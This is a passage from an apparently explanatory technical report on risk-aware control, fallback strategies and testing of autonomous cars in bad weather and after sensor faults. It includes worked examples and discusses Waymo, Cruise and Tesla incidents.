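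The limit must also cover the whole plan. If each of 30 steps has its own 0.1% limit, the total risk can reach 3%. A simple remedy is to divide the limit by 30, so each step gets 0.0033% and z rises to about 4.

### Limiting the average of the worst outcomes

A chance constraint limits only the probability of breaking a limit, so it treats a bump at walking pace and a crash at 50 km/h alike. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) also accounts for severity by averaging over the worst fraction ε of outcomes.

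If a planner simulates 100 possible situations and calculates the gap between the car and a pedestrian in each, CVaR with ε at 5% is the average of the five smallest gaps. A negative gap measures how far the car would run into the space the pedestrian occupies.

| Plan | Five smallest gaps | Share with a collision | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 m | 1% | 1 m |
| B | −9, 1, 1, 1 and 1 m | 1% | −1 m |

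Both plans satisfy a 5% chance constraint, but B's one very bad case makes it fail a rule that CVaR, the average of the worst 5% of cases, must be at least zero. Any plan that satisfies the CVaR rule also satisfies the chance constraint with the same ε, because if a plan broke the chance constraint, the worst 5% of cases would all be negative, and so would their average.

CVaR is also easier to compute with. A count of collisions jumps from one whole number to the next as the plan changes, which makes it hard to search for the best plan. For N simulated gaps hᵢ, the CVaR rule only requires the controller to find some number γ for which

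γ − (1/(N·ε))·Σ max(0, γ − hᵢ) ≥ 0

If each gap depends on the command in a simple enough way, standard software solves this quickly.

When errors follow a bell curve, CVaR makes little difference for the obstacle at 30 metres, lowering the speed from 15.1 to 14.9 m/s at ε = 0.1%. With the occasional large errors in the second row of the table above, it lowers the speed from 12.4 to 10.2 m/s. The protection still depends on the tail the designer assumed. If none of the simulated situations includes a snowflake mistaken for the target, CVaR averages the worst of the harmless situations and leaves that error out.

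### Correcting a command at the last moment

A safety filter sits between the planner and the brakes. It passes safe commands unchanged and alters others as little as possible. The usual design uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter picks the command u that minimises

(u − u_planner)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h

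The condition lets the safety margin h shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. The constant α determines how quickly.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, h can be the distance left over after braking. If the car is to stop 4 metres short, h = d − 4 − v²/(2b), where b is its hardest braking. Leaving out the reaction delay, the condition then becomes

acceleration ≤ b·(α·h/v − 1)

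The next table applies this at 15 m/s, with b = 7 m/s² and α = 1 per second. The last two rows use the distances from the chance constraint.

| Distance the filter uses | Spare distance h | Braking it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m, taken as exact | 9.9 m | 2.4 m/s² |
| 23.8 m, for σ = 2 m | 3.7 m | 5.3 m/s² |
| 11.5 m, for σ = 6 m | −8.6 m | 11 m/s² |

If the planner commands 3 m/s² of braking, the filter leaves this unchanged in the first case and raises it to 5.3 m/s² in the second. In the third, no permitted command satisfies the condition, because the brakes can't deliver the required 11 m/s². The filter can't make up for an approach that was too fast, so the planner has to account for uncertainty when it sets the speed, before the filter intervenes.

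*Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines such a filter with CVaR. An MPC controller follows the route, and the filter corrects its commands when someone crosses the car's path. The filter samples many possible positions for the car and the obstacle from their estimated distributions, then applies the CVaR rule to the barrier condition across all of them.

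The system estimates the obstacle's position by merging distributions from a camera, a lidar and radio messages sent to the car, with fixed weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. In one dimension, the merged standard deviation is the weighted average of the three, so standard deviations of 0.2 metres for the camera, 0.1 for the lidar and 1.0 for the radio give 0.32 metres. Inverse-variance weighting, which assumes independent errors, would give 0.09 metres. The larger figure is sensible when the errors may share a cause. But because the weights are fixed, the system would still give the same weight to a lidar that had started to fail.

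Chang and colleagues ran 100 simulations in each of three settings. A person or cyclist crossed at 4.5 m/s, and a run succeeded if their centre always stayed at least 2.8 metres from the car's centre. The plain filter averages the three measurements and treats the result as exact.

| Filter | Accurate sensors | Satellite position off by about 0.5 m | Same, with radio messages biased by 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
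| Plain | 100% | 67% | 92% |
| Plain, with merged distributions | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| CVaR, with merged distributions | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Better merging alone had mixed effects, so most of the improvement comes from the CVaR rule. Oddly, the plain filter did much better in the third setting than in the second, although the third adds a fault. Perhaps the bias happened to shift the obstacle's estimated position in a way that made the car give it more room. If so, the scores depend partly on the geometry of this one crossing.

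The researchers also installed the system on a full-size vehicle, where it ran in real time and avoided a moving obstacle using noisy position data. This demonstration covers only one scenario and includes no success rate or comparison with the plain filter. Chang and colleagues also assume that all three sensors track the same object. They exclude obstacles that appear suddenly or that the car detects late, although degraded sensors make these cases more common.

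### Adjusting the limits to the weather

The methods described so far require someone to supply the bounds and standard deviations. In VLM-CASE, Yang and colleagues use a vision-language model to set them. Every two seconds, the model classifies the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting in the camera image. A table converts these labels into a friction coefficient and a visibility score between 0 and 1. An MPC controller then keeps the car within the resulting limits and updates its commands 20 times a second.

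The friction coefficient limits braking and cornering together, as described earlier. The visibility score adds to the following distance required by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety:

extra distance = (d₀ + τ·v)·(1 − o)^α

d₀ is a fixed buffer, τ·v is a buffer that grows with speed, and α is an exponent between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, losing a quarter of the visibility adds half the full buffer.

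The table shows the percentage of successful runs in the simulated hard-braking test described earlier, with 18 runs per controller and condition.

| Controller | Dry, clear day | Wet, rainy night | Snow, clear night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MPC | 100 | 50 | 6 |
| Vision-language model sets speed and gap, without safety limits | 100 | 78 | 50 |
| Safety limits fixed for a dry, clear day | 100 | 94 | 50 |
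| Limits adapt to visibility only | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Limits adapt to grip only | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Limits adapt to both | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The results on snow are convincing, because every controller without the right friction value failed in at least half its runs. The evidence for the visibility margin is weaker, since the difference between 94% and 100% is a single run. Yang and colleagues plausibly attribute that difference to the larger gap, which lets the car brake gently and so leaves more grip for steering. The second controller in the table was at a disadvantage, because its original design controlled only speed and Yang and colleagues had to add basic steering.

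With no car ahead on a dry road, adapting did not slow the car, and all of the MPC controllers averaged 58.8 km/h. On snow, the adaptive controller slowed to 44 km/h and finished all 18 runs, while those with fixed assumptions left the lane in 12 of 18. When following another car, the adaptive controller kept an average gap of 24 metres by day and 48 metres on an unlit night.

The scheme depends on correct labels. Before extra training, the model got all four labels right in only 42.5% of test images. Training on simulated images raised this to 98.3%, measured on other images from the same simulator. The labels may also arrive late. The model needs 1.2 seconds per image, and at 90 km/h the car can travel about 80 metres between reaching a new surface and getting a new friction value, unless the camera detects the change from further away. The only road surface labels are dry, wet and snow,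 so the system would have to label black ice or floodwater as one of these.

### Letting the most certain network steer

A car with several networks, each using a different sensor, can also let the least uncertain one drive. An early test of this idea dates from 2018. Lee, Wang and colleagues, in *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies*, built a one-fifth-scale car with a satellite positioning receiver and two cameras. Three networks each turned one sensor's data into a steering command. By dropout sampling, each network produced ten versions of its command, and the car calculated

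variance = spread of the ten commands + average noise the network predicts

The first term measures epistemic uncertainty and the second measures aleatoric uncertainty. The car then followed the network with the lowest variance. Lee and colleagues chose this over averaging the networks' outputs because if one network steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average would steer the car straight into it.

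The tests used a real car on an oval dirt track, with artificial faults added to the sensor data. The satellite position jumped to places outside the track, and grey bars covered parts of the camera images. With only one network driving, the car ran without trouble until that network's sensor became faulty, then crashed promptly in all ten trials. With all three networks available, the car completed 51 laps without a crash, including laps with one or both cameras disturbed.

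This is evidence that uncertainty can keep a vehicle going through a sensor fault, but the laps with camera faults were easier than they sound because the car already followed the satellite network 73% of the time when nothing was wrong. When the left camera was faulty, its share fell just from 14% to 10%, because its uncertainty only doubled. The satellite network's uncertainty rose by orders of magnitude when its data jumped. But a slow drift of a metre or two would still give positions that are on the track and resemble the training data, so the network's uncertainty might stay low while it steered the car into the barrier.

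The three sensors also never failed together. If they had, the method would have followed the least uncertain of three bad commands at full speed, because it always chooses one. A road car needs to slow down when even the lowest variance exceeds a set limit. It also needs variances that are comparable across networks. When Park and colleagues let the most confident of their three detectors decide, the score fell by more than half.

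### Plans that branch later

All the methods so far look for one plan that is acceptable in every situation the car considers plausible. This can be needlessly cautious, because the car will soon know more. A contingency plan has a shared first part and then a separate branch for each possibility:

minimise Σ pᵢ·J(u₀, uᵢ), with every branch safe

Here u₀ is the shared first move, uᵢ is the rest of the plan for possibility i, pᵢ is the probability of that possibility, and J is the cost. The car has to commit only to u₀.

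For the pale lump in the street scene, the plan has one branch that drives over a bag and another that stops for a rock. A planner that used one path for both cases would have to stop for every bag. At a steady speed, the car has two seconds to choose a branch. If it first slows at 1 m/s², it has about 3.2 seconds. By then it can be 21 metres from the lump instead of 32, and the lump covers more than twice as many pixels. If the lump turns out to be a bag, slowing down has delayed the car by less than a second.

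But the car must not count on learning the answer, because rain may blur the lump as badly at 21 metres as at 60. The plan is safe only if the car takes the stopping branch whenever it still doesn't know by the deadline. The plan must also have few branches, since the computer couldn't handle a separate one for every combination of what other road users might do. If a danger has no branch of its own, the car is protected from it only if the precautions for another danger happen to work for it too.

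### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt.

Waymo lost the car even though it had detected the danger and responded cautiously. Slowing down helps with an uncertain obstacle because it shortens the stopping distance, softens any impact and gives the sensors more time, but deep moving water carries off slow cars too. Some invented losses illustrate the difference, assuming a 10% chance that the danger is real. Stopping means a loss of 10 whether or not the danger is real, and slowing when there is no danger means a loss of 2. Hitting the obstacle at full speed,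 or entering the flood at any speed, means a loss of 1,000. Slowing reduces the average loss from a real obstacle to 50, because the car can usually still stop.

| Action | Expected loss, possible obstacle | Expected loss, possible flood |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 100 | 100 |
| Slow down | 6.8 | 101.8 |
| Stop | 10 | 10 |

Slowing is the best choice for the obstacle but the worst for the flood, because the car loses time and still ends up in the water. A planner that responds to all uncertainty by slowing down will therefore fail in the flood even if its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Slowing helps there only as the first part of a contingency plan in which the car stops at the water's edge unless it has established that the water is shallow. This is hard to establish because cameras and lidar measure the water's surface, not its depth. A car with a precise map of the road's height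 might estimate the depth from the water level.

Waymo's report gives no cause. On the day of the incident, the company restricted where and when its cars could drive if there was a higher risk of flooding. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles (recall 26E026). NHTSA's acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), records that the permanent remedy was still under development on 11 May.

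The restrictions depended on weather warnings arriving in time. On 20 May, another empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road, and the company halted service in five cities, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. In AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), Waymo says that Atlanta flooded before the authorities issued a flash flood advisory. A passenger there spent two and a half hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes, because her car got stuck three times.

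Waymo resumed passenger service in San Antonio in September with software meant to detect floodwater better and route around it (CultureMap, *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident*, 2026). In November, several cars caused traffic jams in San Francisco when they could not get through flooded streets during a storm, and Waymo paused the service (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). A blocked street is much less serious than a car in a torrent, but it still causes harm, particularly if an ambulance needs to get past.

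### Overcaution, wrong estimates and computing time

Planning for worst-case bounds can leave a car hardly moving, as in the freezing robot problem, and critics of uncertainty-aware control worry about this. But modelling uncertainty explicitly can also remove unnecessary caution. Suppose the distance estimate has a standard deviation of 2 metres and the braking distance one of 1.5 metres. If separate teams each add a margin that their error exceeds only 0.1% of the time, the total is 10.8 metres and the car may drive at 13.3 m/s. If the errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 metres. A single 0.1% margin for both is then 7.7 metres, and the car may drive at 14.5 m/s. VLM-CASE likewise kept its large gaps for the conditions that needed them.

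The objection that the estimates may be wrong is harder to answer. If the car estimates the standard deviation at 2 metres when it is really 6, its 6.2-metre margin fails in 15% of cases, 150 times the limit of 0.1%. A degraded sensor can cause this kind of mistake, as in the earlier example of the slipped camera.

A flawed margin is better than none, since a car that plans for the best guess fails in 50% of cases. Engineers can reduce the harm from a flawed margin by setting separate error ranges for each kind of weather, or by requiring the plan to work for every distribution close to the estimated one. They can also add a speed limit that doesn't depend on the estimate, such as one that applies whenever a sensor check raises an alarm. None of these measures helps with an object that perception missed entirely. The car's only protection then is to drive slowly enough to stop within its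 reliable detection range.

Computing time is less of a problem than it was. A chance constraint that assumes a bell curve adds only a subtraction to the planning calculation, and a tube adds a margin that engineers calculate beforehand. The 2018 model car ran its three networks 20 times a second on a modest graphics card, and Chang and colleagues' filter ran in real time on a full-size vehicle. Slow calculations can run alongside fast ones, as the vision-language model does in VLM-CASE.

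Estimating a small risk by simulation takes many runs. If a planner simulates 1,000 situations and finds no collision, the true risk could still be 0.3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 simulations without a collision, and showing that it is below one in ten million takes about 30 million. No car can run that many several times a second, so for very small risks the planner has to assume a shape for the error distribution. Cantelli's inequality shows how much higher the true risk can be if that assumption is wrong.

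Sometimes the search finds no plan that satisfies every limit, for instance when an obstacle appears inside the stopping distance. Designers can let the controller break the limits by as little as possible, which usually means braking as hard as the road allows. If the cause is a failed sensor rather than an obstacle, the car can instead follow its last good plan to the end. It then stops on road that was clear a moment earlier, but it may be in the middle lane of a motorway.

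## Slowing, stopping and clearing the road after a failure

A car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway can no longer run into anything, but traffic behind can still hit it. Designers therefore want the car to end up somewhere safer than a live lane after a fallback, which is what the car or its driver does when normal driving can't continue.

SAE International calls the stopped state at the end of a fallback a minimal risk condition. The name is misleading, because some other action might carry less risk. As Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the definition requires only a stable stop that is meant to reduce the risk of a crash.

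### What each fallback still needs

The first four options run from the mildest to the most drastic. The fifth needs a person in the driver's seat.

| Fallback | Sensors | Computers | Steering and brakes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue more slowly | A view at least as long as the new stopping distance | Full driving software | Both, with a backup | For the rest of the trip |
| Leave the fast road | The same, plus a view to the side and behind | Full driving software | Both, with a backup | Several minutes |
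| Pull over | A view of the next lane and the stopping place | Software that can change lanes and stop | Both | About half a minute |
| Stop in lane | None, if the car follows its last good plan | A small backup that stores the plan | Brakes, and usually steering | Several seconds, then hazard lights |
| Hand over to a person | Enough to keep driving until the person takes over | Full driving software until then | Controls that a person can operate | At least as long as the notice period |

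The least drastic fallbacks need the most working equipment, so a serious fault may leave only the most drastic one. A car that can no longer see behind it can slow down in its lane, but it can't safely cross another lane to reach the hard shoulder. The road also limits the choice, because many tunnels, bridges and roadworks have no shoulder.

### Shutting down safely or driving on

A fail-safe system only has to shut down without causing harm, while a fail-operational system has to keep working after a fault, at least for a while.

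A slow shuttle can often manage with the first kind. Braking gently at 2 m/s² from 15 km/h, it stops in about two seconds and just over 4 metres. Computer scientists in Magdeburg, Germany, tested this kind of fallback on an EasyMile EZ10, a six-person shuttle with eight lidars and two cameras. Their software detects when weather or vegetation disturbs the sensor data and tries to correct it. According to heise online's *Autonomous vehicles*, the software could partly correct the data in moderate rain or snow. In heavy rain or snow, the correction was not always good enough, and the shuttle then made a controlled stop.

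The University of Magdeburg's *KI zieht die Notbremse* (2026) adds that the software detected fog very reliably but could only partly correct for it. In places, plants blocked the sensors so badly that the shuttle couldn't safely go on. In extreme conditions it sometimes stopped purely as a precaution. The project's leader, Christoph Steup, regards this as a strong scientific result but also as something to fix before regular service. The university gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or number of trials, so readers can't work out how often the shuttle would stop on an ordinary wet day.

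A car can't simply switch off at motorway speed. Suppose its steering fails at 100 km/h while it is in the centre of its lane, with 0.8 metres to spare on each side, and pointing one degree away from the lane's direction. It will reach the edge of the lane after 46 metres, but it needs 55 metres to stop, even braking at 7 m/s² on a dry road. The car therefore has to keep steering to stop in its own lane, and it also needs working sensors to reach the shoulder.

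In an ordinary car, the driver is part of the backup, because they can still turn the wheel and press the brake pedal if the electronics fail. A driverless car needs a second system for steering and braking, with its own computer and power supply. This system has to be independent of the first, so that a single fault can't disable both (a common-cause failure).

The backup computer also shouldn't have to work for long. Suppose it fails on average once in 10,000 hours. The chance that it fails during a 15-second pull-over is about 1 in 2.4 million. If the car drives on for an hour to finish the trip, the chance rises to 1 in 10,000.

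### How long a driver needs to take over

A Level 3 car can ask its driver to take over, but the driver may be watching a film. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), an input usually counts as deliberate if the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10%.

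Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average take-over times from 129 studies, almost all of them in driving simulators. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest comes from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, so it partly reflects how long they chose to wait.

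Drivers took longer to take over when they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the request came with a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. That last effect suggests that the studies may underestimate how long real drivers take, since they could go months between requests. Age had no consistent effect.

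Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers can take much longer to take over control than the averages in the 129 studies, and that the collisions come from these outliers. If takeover times have a mean of 2.72 seconds and a median of 2.3, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 2.7% of drivers need more than 7 seconds and 0.6% need more than 10.

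Two earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues cite reached similar limits. One concluded that less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other found 10 seconds adequate. Liang and colleagues report that very short notice produces fast but poor takeovers, while very long notice adds little safety, and drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm.

Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems in Europe and Japan, a car whose driver doesn't respond to a request to take over must wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself. If it has a severe fault, it may begin at once. It should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 100 km/h, a car covers 278 metres in 10 seconds and another 96 while braking at that rate, so it may have to drive itself for about 375 metres after a fault, even with a driver on board. Level 2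 systems aren't guaranteed to keep driving themselves after a fault.

How much notice a car can give its driver depends on the cause of the problem. It can give the timely warning that Ritter (2025) calls for if fog thickens over several minutes, but not if a laser suddenly burns out. Paderborn University notes that rain, snow and fog disturb sensors quite often in Germany. The driver can't see well in those conditions either, so handing over control helps less than it does when condensation blocks a camera's view on a clear day.

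### What remote staff can do

A driverless car can get help from staff in a control centre. They typically answer a question, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggest a route around an obstacle, while the car steers and brakes. Steering from a distance is risky at speed, because a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres during a half-second delay in the video. Staff can also talk to passengers and send a crew to collect the car.

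Remote assistance works best when few cars need it at once. If 100 cars request help at the same moment and ten assistants each spend two minutes per request, the last cars wait 18 minutes before an assistant gets to them. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for confirmation first. Waymo said a spike in these requests delayed the answers and added to congestion.

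A storm or power cut can also disable the mobile network, so the car may lose its connection just when it most needs help. It must therefore be able to reach a safe stop without remote help. But if it needs permission to move off again, it will stay where it is until the network returns. Designers have to weigh a blocked street against the danger of letting the car move off without permission, as Cruise's robotaxis could.

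### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructs what happened next, using reports that Cruise commissioned from outside investigators.

| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
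|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is pulling over |
| 5.8 | The car detects wheel slip and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h, and might have dragged her as far as 30 metres if her body hadn't made the wheel slip. She survived with severe injuries.

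Cruise reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that its software chose between pulling over and staying put according to the type of collision. When one of its robotaxis hit a pedestrian, the software wrongly classified the impact as a collision from the side, and the car pulled over. The engineering firm Exponent found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her and had its own position wrong, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

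The investigators found no hardware or software failure. The fallback worked as designed but relied on an incorrect assessment of the crash. A camera on the car's left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not recognise them as part of a person.

Cruise recalled 950 driving systems and said that its update would have kept the car stationary. But updating how the car classifies collisions can't ensure that it will classify the next unusual one correctly. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) recommends the simpler safeguard of waiting for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. The remote staff connected within five seconds and could see from the video that the car had hit someone. On a street with a 40 km/h limit, a car that stands still for half a minute usually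 does little harm, so moving at once had little benefit.

### Two Teslas stationary on freeways

Standing still is much more dangerous on a freeway. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how two Tesla drivers died in October 2025 after their cars stopped completely in live lanes. One car stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9:25 pm on 6 October, and a lorry knocked it into another lorry. The other stopped on Loop 202 in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 am on 31 October, and a pickup truck hit it from behind.

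The crashes received wide attention only in late August and September 2026, after Electrek matched them to reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA. In both reports, Tesla confirmed that a driver assistance system was engaged and that the car's speed was zero. It redacted the crash description, the software version and the field on the system's operating area as confidential business information.

The public record therefore does not explain why either car stopped. The system may have reacted to an object that wasn't there, or stopped because the driver no longer responded to its warnings. The driver or a mechanical fault may also have stopped the car. Engineers would have to fix perception if the system reacted to a nonexistent object. If it stopped because the driver was unresponsive, the fallback itself would have left the driver in danger, and engineers would have to make the car stop somewhere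 safer.

The longer a stopped car stays in its lane, the more likely it is to be hit. As a rough example, suppose 1,500 vehicles an hour approach it, and each driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to avoid it. After 20 minutes, 500 vehicles have arrived, and the chance that one of them has hit the car is 4.9%. The risk per vehicle is probably higher at night, particularly if the fault has also cut power to the hazard lights.

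Police can protect a stopped car with a traffic break, driving slowly across the lanes behind it to hold back traffic, but other cars have to cooperate. A video from Highway 280 in San Francisco shows a Waymo trying to pass police officers during a traffic break. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that this was one of two incidents behind California's freeway ban. While its cars stay off freeways, Waymo gathers little new evidence of how its fallbacks work at freeway speeds.

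### Flooded streets in San Francisco

On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes how a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that cars could still use. Stopping protected the car from being swept away, as another car was in a San Antonio flood in April, but it held up the traffic behind.

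The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists a second disabled car, at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. It paused the service around 11 a.m. and had not resumed it by 3 p.m.

These reports don't establish why the cars got stuck. The car on Oak Street may not have recognised that the next lane was passable, or it may have recognised this and waited for a remote assistant. Water may have damaged the car on Bayshore Boulevard, or its software may have stopped it from continuing. More remote assistants would help if the delay was in answering the car, but not if water had damaged it.

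A pause stops new trips, but cars already on the road still need somewhere to go, and flooding may already have cut off their routes. Waymo acted earlier the next time, suspending rides from 23 November ahead of storms forecast for Thanksgiving week, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). This avoids the need for a fallback in the storm, but passengers lose the service even if the streets stay dry.

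### Losing the front lidar at 100 km/h in rain

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 100 km/h on a wet motorway when its front lidar fails and its sensor checks detect the failure. With a half-second delay and 3.9 m/s² of braking, the car needs 113 metres to stop. In this rain, the lidar could detect a person 120 metres away, but the cameras and radar can detect one only within 60 metres. The car therefore has to slow to about 70 km/h, whatever it does next. If it brakes at 2 m/s² to give the traffic behind time to react, slowing down takes four seconds and 95 metres. During that time, it couldn't stop for an obstacle that appeared at the limit of its view.

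The next exit is 2 km away and the destination 30 km. To compare the options, assume these crash rates, which are invented:

- driving at 70 km/h without the lidar leads to 1 crash per 100,000 minutes
- if spray is blinding the cameras too, the car slows to 50 km/h and the rate rises to 100 per 100,000 minutes
- standing in the lane has the risk calculated above, and standing on the hard shoulder has a hundredth of the risk per minute
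- reaching the shoulder takes half a minute, and a recovery crew takes 20 minutes to arrive

The table gives the expected number of crashes per 100,000 such faults. The last row applies only to a car with a driver on board. It assumes that 0.6% of drivers don't respond within 10 seconds and that the car then stops in its lane. It leaves out any mistakes the driver makes after taking over.

| Action | Cameras and radar work | Cameras failing too |
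|---|---|---|
| Continue slowly to the destination | 26 | 3,500 |
| Leave at the next exit | 2 | 240 |
| Pull onto the hard shoulder and wait | 51 | 100 |
| Stop in lane and wait | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Hand over to a driver | 30 | 46 |

If the cameras and radar work, the car should take the exit. If the cameras are failing too, a driverless car should pull onto the shoulder, because even two more minutes of driving are riskier than waiting there. Stopping in the lane is by far the worst option in both cases and should be reserved for faults that leave the car unable to do anything else. Most of the risk in handing control to a driver comes from the few drivers who don't respond, so handovers would be much safer if the car could take the exit by itself in those cases.

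The car may not know whether its cameras are failing, because the rain that weakens them can also make their failure hard to detect. If p is the probability that the cameras are failing, the expected number of crashes is 2 + 238p for the exit and 51 + 49p for the shoulder. The two are equal when p is about 26%. The car should take the exit if p is lower than that and pull over at once if it is higher.

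## Testing the car and deciding whether it is safe enough

The motorway example used invented crash rates. A company that programs such a choice into a real car has to measure how often the car crashes under each option and check whether the software still chooses correctly when the lidar fails. Simulated tests can cover thousands of rare situations but leave out much of the real world. Tests on public roads include nearly all of it, but the car seldom meets any particular rare situation.

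| Test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded drives | Whether a planned path would have hit anyone | The effects of the car's own actions |
| Interactive simulation | Whether errors build up and the car recovers | Real sensors and real people |
| Fault injection | Whether the car copes with a chosen fault | Faults nobody thought of |
| Test track or weather chamber | How real sensors, tyres and brakes perform | Ordinary traffic and most kinds of weather |
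| Road driving with a supervisor | Which situations the software gets wrong | Crashes that the supervisor prevents |
| Driverless service | How often the car crashes | Conditions in which the company doesn't offer rides |

### Replaying recorded drives

Open-loop tests, such as the radar comparison described earlier, replay recorded drives so that engineers can compare planners on identical input. The engineers count a collision if the planned path overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.

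*GraphWorld* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner this way on the nuScenes recordings, with and without synthetic snow, rain and fog. The planner extends an earlier one, SparseDrive, with a network that models how the car and nearby road users affect each other. The table gives the percentage of plans with a collision, averaged over forecasts of one, two and three seconds.

| Planner | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog |
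|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| MomAD | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| GraphWorld | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

About one in 600 of GraphWorld's plans collides in bad weather, compared with one in 1,250 on clean data. This is a substantial improvement over SparseDrive, but the lead over MomAD is only 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points, or roughly one frame in test recordings of about 6,000.

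These figures are not crash rates. A real car replaces each plan within a fraction of a second, so it may correct a bad plan before it hits anyone. Its errors may also build up, which replay can't show.

### Simulation in which the car's actions matter

In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car as the software commands and generates the next sensor data from the new position. Song and colleagues also ran their planner, GraphWorld, on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes with difficult situations such as merging and emergency braking. GraphWorld completed 25% of the routes successfully, compared with 17% for SparseDrive. Their average errors were much closer in the benchmark's open-loop test, at 0.79 metres for GraphWorld and 0.87 metres for SparseDrive.

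A planner that almost never collided in replay failed three quarters of the simulated routes. The routes are much harder than ordinary traffic, so the failure rate doesn't predict how often the planner would fail on the road. Song and colleagues added snow, rain and fog only in replay, so their tests don't show whether GraphWorld would drive better than its rivals in bad weather.

Companies also use closed-loop simulation to reconstruct real crashes. Waymo did this for fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, substituting its own software for one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is more informative, because software that keeps to the speed limit and cannot be impaired by alcohol would not start many of these crashes.

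### Adding faults on purpose

Suppose a certain lidar fault occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would encounter it about once every ten days, so 3,000 encounters would take 82 years. Engineers can inject the fault 3,000 times in simulation within days. If the car responds safely every time, they can be 95% confident that it responds dangerously in fewer than 0.1% of cases. At one fault per 10,000 hours, that means less than one dangerous response in 10 million hours.

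The calculation holds only if the injected faults resemble real ones. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested several driving programs with noisy lidar data. They trained the programs by reinforcement learning in a simulator that recreated recorded traffic. One version of the driving program also received a second network's prediction of how many time steps remained until the car would crash or leave the road.

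The researchers added random errors from a bell curve to the lidar distances and ran 500 scenes at each noise level. They gave the car 2 penalty points for each time step in which it collided and 2 for each in which it was off the road. With a training method called constrained policy optimization, the ordinary program's average penalty rose from about 2 to more than 10, even at fairly low noise, while the version with the forecast stayed below 3 at every level.

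The forecast also made the program more cautious. On clean data, this version reached its destination in 82% of scenes, compared with 88% for the ordinary version. The forecast did not help every training method. On Boston recordings with no added noise, it roughly doubled the cost for two of the other four methods.

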